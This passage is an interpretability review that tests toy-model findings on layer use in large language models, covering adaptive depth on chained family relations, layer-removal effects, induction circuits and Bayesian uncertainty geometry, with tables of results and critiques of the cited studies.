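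In a patching experiment that doesn't rely on a lens, they copied the state at the answer position from a run on a sentiment question into a run on a multiple-choice question. When they patched an early layer, Pythia 6.9B still answered with A, B, C or D, but when they patched a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". The switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. This is good evidence that the model determines the type of answer partway through, but the patch also carries over any answer already selected, so it can't show when the model selects between the options.

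### Do harder problems take more layers?

In toy models, longer chains of lookups needed more layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Llama by calculating an average layer number, weighted by each layer's influence $e_l$ on later computation:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

This score did not rise with the number of steps in factual questions or the difficulty of mathematics problems, in tests with 20 examples at each level. However, $e_l$ counted only effects on later positions, where the second half of the model has little influence. If harder questions required more computation in the late layers at the current position, the score would not reflect it.

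In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on HellaSwag (sensible continuations of a text), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and AIME24 (problems from a competition for strong school students). They estimated effective depth, the number of layers a model relies on, in three ways. The first estimate is the layer where the cosine between writes and the residual stream turns from negative to positive. The other two compare the logit-lens readout with the final output. One is the layer where the KL divergence between them falls below half its maximum, and the other is the layer where the overlap between their top five tokens first exceeds 0.3. The table gives the results as percentages of total depth.

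| Model | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Cosine | 58 | 65 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | KL divergence | 85 | 85 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Top-five overlap | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Cosine | 69 | 73 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | KL divergence | 95 | 91 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Top-five overlap | 97 | 94 | 95 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth does not adapt to difficulty. Their results show no consistent trend, but their measures, which they acknowledge are somewhat unstable, differ by up to 38 percentage points on where effective depth ends for the same model and questions. In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the estimate from KL divergence was 75 per cent on HellaSwag, 7 per cent on GSM8K and 89 per cent on AIME24. The study can therefore rule out a large, general shift with difficulty, but not a change of a few layers.

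Curth and colleagues controlled the difficulty more tightly. Each of their family stories contains a chain of 2 to 10 relations, and the answer is always one of 14 single-token words, such as "aunt" or "grandson". They generated 100 stories of each length and tested models from five families, with up to 14 billion parameters. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, logit-lens accuracy rose several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. In most smaller models, it began to rise at the same layer for every length.

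In their patching experiments, information about the changed relation generally started to spread to other positions at an earlier layer in longer stories, which left more layers to combine it with the rest of the story. Among the simplest stories, the information also reached the last position earlier in longer ones, but this did not hold for stories with more varied relations. These results fit their description of "some limited evidence" of adaptive depth.

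The two studies' conclusions differ largely because they measure different things. HellaSwag and AIME24 differ in subject, format and length as well as difficulty, whereas the family stories differ mainly in the number of relations. Hu and colleagues also average over many answer tokens, most of which may be easy. If one token in 50 needs ten extra layers, the average rises by only 0.2 layers. Curth and colleagues check whether a single token is right, rather than how closely the readout matches the whole final distribution.

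Fine-tuning produced clearer evidence. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family stories, either by updating every weight or by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights, here only in attention. Both kinds of model used more layers to combine information from longer chains. In the readouts, however, only the fully fine-tuned models took longer to reach the answer when the chain was longer. The fully fine-tuned models also lost their general language ability and did worse on chains of 11 to 15 relations, while the LoRA models kept their language ability and handled the longer chains well.

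Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions jumps suddenly at a certain layer. Fine-tuning did not move the jump to another layer, and they conclude that the architecture determines its position. But they used only LoRA, which barely changed the depth of the readouts in the family stories either. Full fine-tuning might move the jump.

Csordás and colleagues found a similar result when they trained 244-million-parameter models from scratch on mathematics problems alone. These models used deeper layers for later steps, while a fine-tuned Llama model did not do so for most examples. The comparison covers only four problems, but together with the family stories it suggests that broad pretraining, rather than the Transformer architecture, keeps models from adapting their depth.

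### How do the toy-model findings compare?

| Toy-model finding | Status in large models | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attention gathers evidence before MLPs refine it | Partly confirmed | The balance shifts from attention to MLPs with depth, but the order within a layer is untested |
| Every layer is necessary | Contradicted | Skipping one middle layer leaves most top predictions unchanged |
| Layers improve a guess or carry out successive steps | Partly confirmed | Late layers refine predictions, but extra steps only sometimes take extra layers |
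| Internal states represent beliefs geometrically | Partly confirmed | Some states track uncertainty, but there are no correct beliefs to compare them with |
| Two attention layers cooperate to continue a repeated sequence | Confirmed | Similar pairs occur in large models, though not at fixed layers |

In the one-layer Mess3 models, attention added up evidence and the MLP corrected the sum. Large models show a related pattern across their depth. Lad and colleagues found that attention outputs are largest relative to MLP outputs in the early layers, and Csordás and colleagues found that the mid-depth drop in relative write size was sharpest for attention. But output size is a poor measure of influence, and in GPT-2 attention's share rises again in the final layers. The toy result predicts that the MLP corrects what attention has just added in the same layer, but neither study tests this.

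The claim that every layer is necessary fails for large language models' top predictions on ordinary text, but the disagreement is partly due to different measures. The bijection model's entropy error was so small that even a tenfold rise after removing a layer would hardly change how often it agrees with the full model on the top token. The result also depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a test of general knowledge but a larger effect on mathematics.

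The total number of layers matters too. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares each layer with its best linear approximation and counts the layer as effective if its nonlinear processing significantly affects performance. All 12 layers were effective in a 12-layer model, compared with 18 in a 32-layer model. Every layer in a six-layer toy model could therefore be necessary simply because the model has so few.

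Induction is the toy-model finding that holds most clearly in large language models. To find layers that directly use each other's output, Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's output from the input of each later layer, without letting the change spread any further. Only a few pairs of layers interacted strongly across positions, as one would expect from induction heads, and the layers in some pairs were far apart. The experiment identifies layers rather than heads, so it doesn't prove that each pair performs induction.

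Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied heads that attend to the previous token, which supply the first half of the induction circuit. These heads developed very similarly across random seeds and across Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. In larger models, they appeared earlier in training and became stronger. The layer containing them varied more between models, so the toy circuit predicts the order of the two induction steps better than it predicts which layers they occur in.

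### Does the Bayesian geometry survive?

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, examined nine pretrained models for the internal patterns they had found in their wind-tunnel models. In the wind-tunnel models, the value vectors of the last attention layer varied mostly along one direction, which tracked the entropy of the prediction. The entropy of the attention weights also fell with depth, meaning that attention became more focused. The table shows the percentage of the variation in the value vectors that lies along their two main directions, and the percentage by which attention entropy fell from the first layer to the last.

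| Model | Variation, mixed prompts | Variation, mathematics | Fall in attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind-tunnel models | – | 88–95 | 85–90 |
| Phi-2 | 61 | 64 | 86 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51 | 74 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21 | 48 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 53 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 20 | 50 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 14 | 39 | 5 |

The wind-tunnel tasks have no mixed prompts, so their figure is in the mathematics column only for comparison. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the geometry persists in every model, while the focusing of attention depends on the architecture. They attribute the lack of focusing in DeepSeek-V2-Lite to the narrow bottleneck that compresses its keys and values. The older DeepSeek model supports that explanation, but the two models also differ in other ways, such as V2-Lite sending each token through only some of its MLPs.

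Other figures in the paper weaken the claim about geometry. If limiting prompts to mathematics isolates a direction for uncertainty, that direction should track entropy more closely, but it tracked entropy less closely in all three models with published figures. The size of the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.14 in Pythia-410M, from 0.34 to 0.16 in Phi-2 and from 0.59 to 0.51 in Llama. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how much of the variation on mixed prompts the main direction explains in Pythia-410M, with 80 per cent in one place and 12 to 25 per cent in another.

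Agarwal and colleagues report a third pattern, that the columns of the key matrices are close to right angles to each other. But random directions in a space of many dimensions are also nearly at right angles. In $d$ dimensions, the average size of their cosine is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

The key columns of Pythia-410M have 1,024 dimensions, so random columns would have an average cosine of 0.025. The trained columns average 0.11 to 0.13, which puts them further from right angles than random ones. The paper also gives a second random baseline of about 0.10, calculated from the 64 key dimensions instead. Untrained Pythia matrices have values of about 0.35 to 0.45, so training seems to bring the columns closer to right angles, though this is a weaker result than finding separate directions for separate hypotheses.

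The best evidence comes from a task for which the Bayesian entropy was calculated. Each prompt labels up to eight words as positive or negative and then gives another word to label. In four of the five models tested, the position of the last layer's state along its main direction correlated with the Bayesian entropy at about 0.65 to 0.80. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the correlation was only 0.03. The average difference between the entropy of the models' predictions and the Bayesian entropy ranged from 0.23 to 0.59 bits.

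However, the reference depends only on the label counts and ignores the meanings of the words. A language model can also use the meaning of a word like "happy", so its predictions may reasonably differ from the reference. Shuffling the labels within a prompt does not change the counts or the reference, but it removed most of the movement along the main direction. The models must therefore have responded to something other than the counts.

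Agarwal and colleagues also removed the main direction from the value vectors at five layers of Pythia-410M. The correlation between this direction and the entropy of the predictions fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the accuracy of those entropies changed by less than 1 per cent. They conclude that the direction is a trace of the inference and doesn't perform it. Other directions may also still carry information about uncertainty, as in Jiang's single-direction deletions in small models. The study gives moderate evidence that pretrained models represent uncertainty, but it doesn't test whether they hold full belief states like those in Mess3.

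### Why might a finding fail to transfer?

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) describes three ways a model could use many layers. The layers could build increasingly abstract features, follow a smooth path in small steps, or average many similar estimates. In the last case, each layer matters less as the model gets deeper. If $L$ layers contribute estimates with independent errors, the squared error of their average is proportional to $1/L$. Losing one layer of 6 raises this error by 20 per cent, but losing one of 64 raises it by only 1.6 per cent. A researcher could therefore conclude that every layer is necessary in the smaller model but not in the larger one, even if both work in the same way.

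Normalisation also weakens late layers. Each layer reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream, so its write doesn't depend on the length of the stream. For any positive number $c$,

$$g_l(c\,h) = g_l(h), \qquad \text{so} \qquad g_l'(c\,h) = \frac{1}{c}\,g_l'(h)$$

where $g_l'$ is the derivative of the write with respect to the state. If the stream is five times as long, a change of a given size in the stream affects the layer's write only a fifth as much. Unless the layer's weights grow to compensate, it therefore responds less and less to what earlier layers add. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* reports that deeper layers do become more like the identity function, which passes its input on unchanged. Toy models without normalisation can't show this effect, and in shallow ones the stream has little room to grow.

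*Write Back the Δ* (2026) points out that a layer can be useful even if it responds weakly to earlier layers. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) also reports inefficient use of depth in protein models, including some that don't predict the next token, although the form of the inefficiency varies with the architecture and training objective.

A large model must also use the same weights for many tasks. A toy model can use its first layer for the first step of an algorithm, but a language model needs its early layers to combine tokens into words. Curth and colleagues found that LoRA models kept this early phase, during which relations did not yet mix across positions. Fully fine-tuned models lost it and used every layer for the family stories. The first step of the same algorithm may therefore come much later in a pretrained model than in a toy model.

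When the correct distribution is unknown, a good prediction can look bad. On stories with ten relations, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50 per cent accuracy in the middle layers but only 10 per cent at the end, where its top token was often a blank line to fill in. The model may have worked out the relation and then predicted a different format, because the prompts did not follow the format it had learned in training. From accuracy alone, the last layers would appear to have damaged the answer.

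Toy models are also trained differently from large language models. They often see a small dataset many times and can show grokking, a sudden improvement on new examples long after they have memorised the training set. Barez and colleagues write that nobody has shown that the quantitative results of grokking experiments carry over to large-scale pretraining.

### Are toy models a good source of predictions?

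The main argument for toy models is that they suggest mechanisms specific enough to look for elsewhere. Researchers learned from the induction circuit, for example, which heads to look for and in what order. Toy results also suggest when a model's use of depth should adapt to the problem. A model trained on one multi-step task can benefit from spreading the steps over its layers, which is consistent with the results of full fine-tuning and training from scratch. Some predictions from training experiments have held up too. Barez and colleagues describe two studies outside the grokking setting in which new attention structures or circuits formed before the corresponding ability improved.

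Toy models can also reveal errors in an attribution method even if they don't resemble large models. In a four-layer model, direct attribution credited a layer with a contribution that another layer erased, so researchers need to check for the same error before relying on the method in an 80-layer model.

The case against toy models is especially strong for questions about layers, because layer use depends on the things that toy models simplify. A toy model has few spare layers, usually one task and sometimes no normalisation. Even correct measurements of it may be weak evidence of how much a given layer contributes in a model ten times as deep.

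Loose criteria also create a risk of seeing toy-model patterns in every large model. Agarwal and colleagues expected attention entropy to fall by more than 30 per cent. It didn't fall that much in the Mistral models, but they called these a boundary case rather than a counterexample, arguing that Bayesian updating doesn't require focused attention. They may be right, but if so, strong focusing in other models is weaker evidence for the theory.

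A better test would measure how many extra layers a model needs for longer chains, because this gives a prediction that could clearly fail. Toy models combined lookups by doubling in the $k$-hop task, so if large models do the same, going from 2 hops to 10 should take two or three extra layers. It would take eight if each layer resolved only one more relation. The fully fine-tuned models would suit this test because their answers appear later for longer chains and the family stories have known intermediate relations. But these models had lost their general language ability, so a positive result would still need to be checked in a model that can do more than one task.
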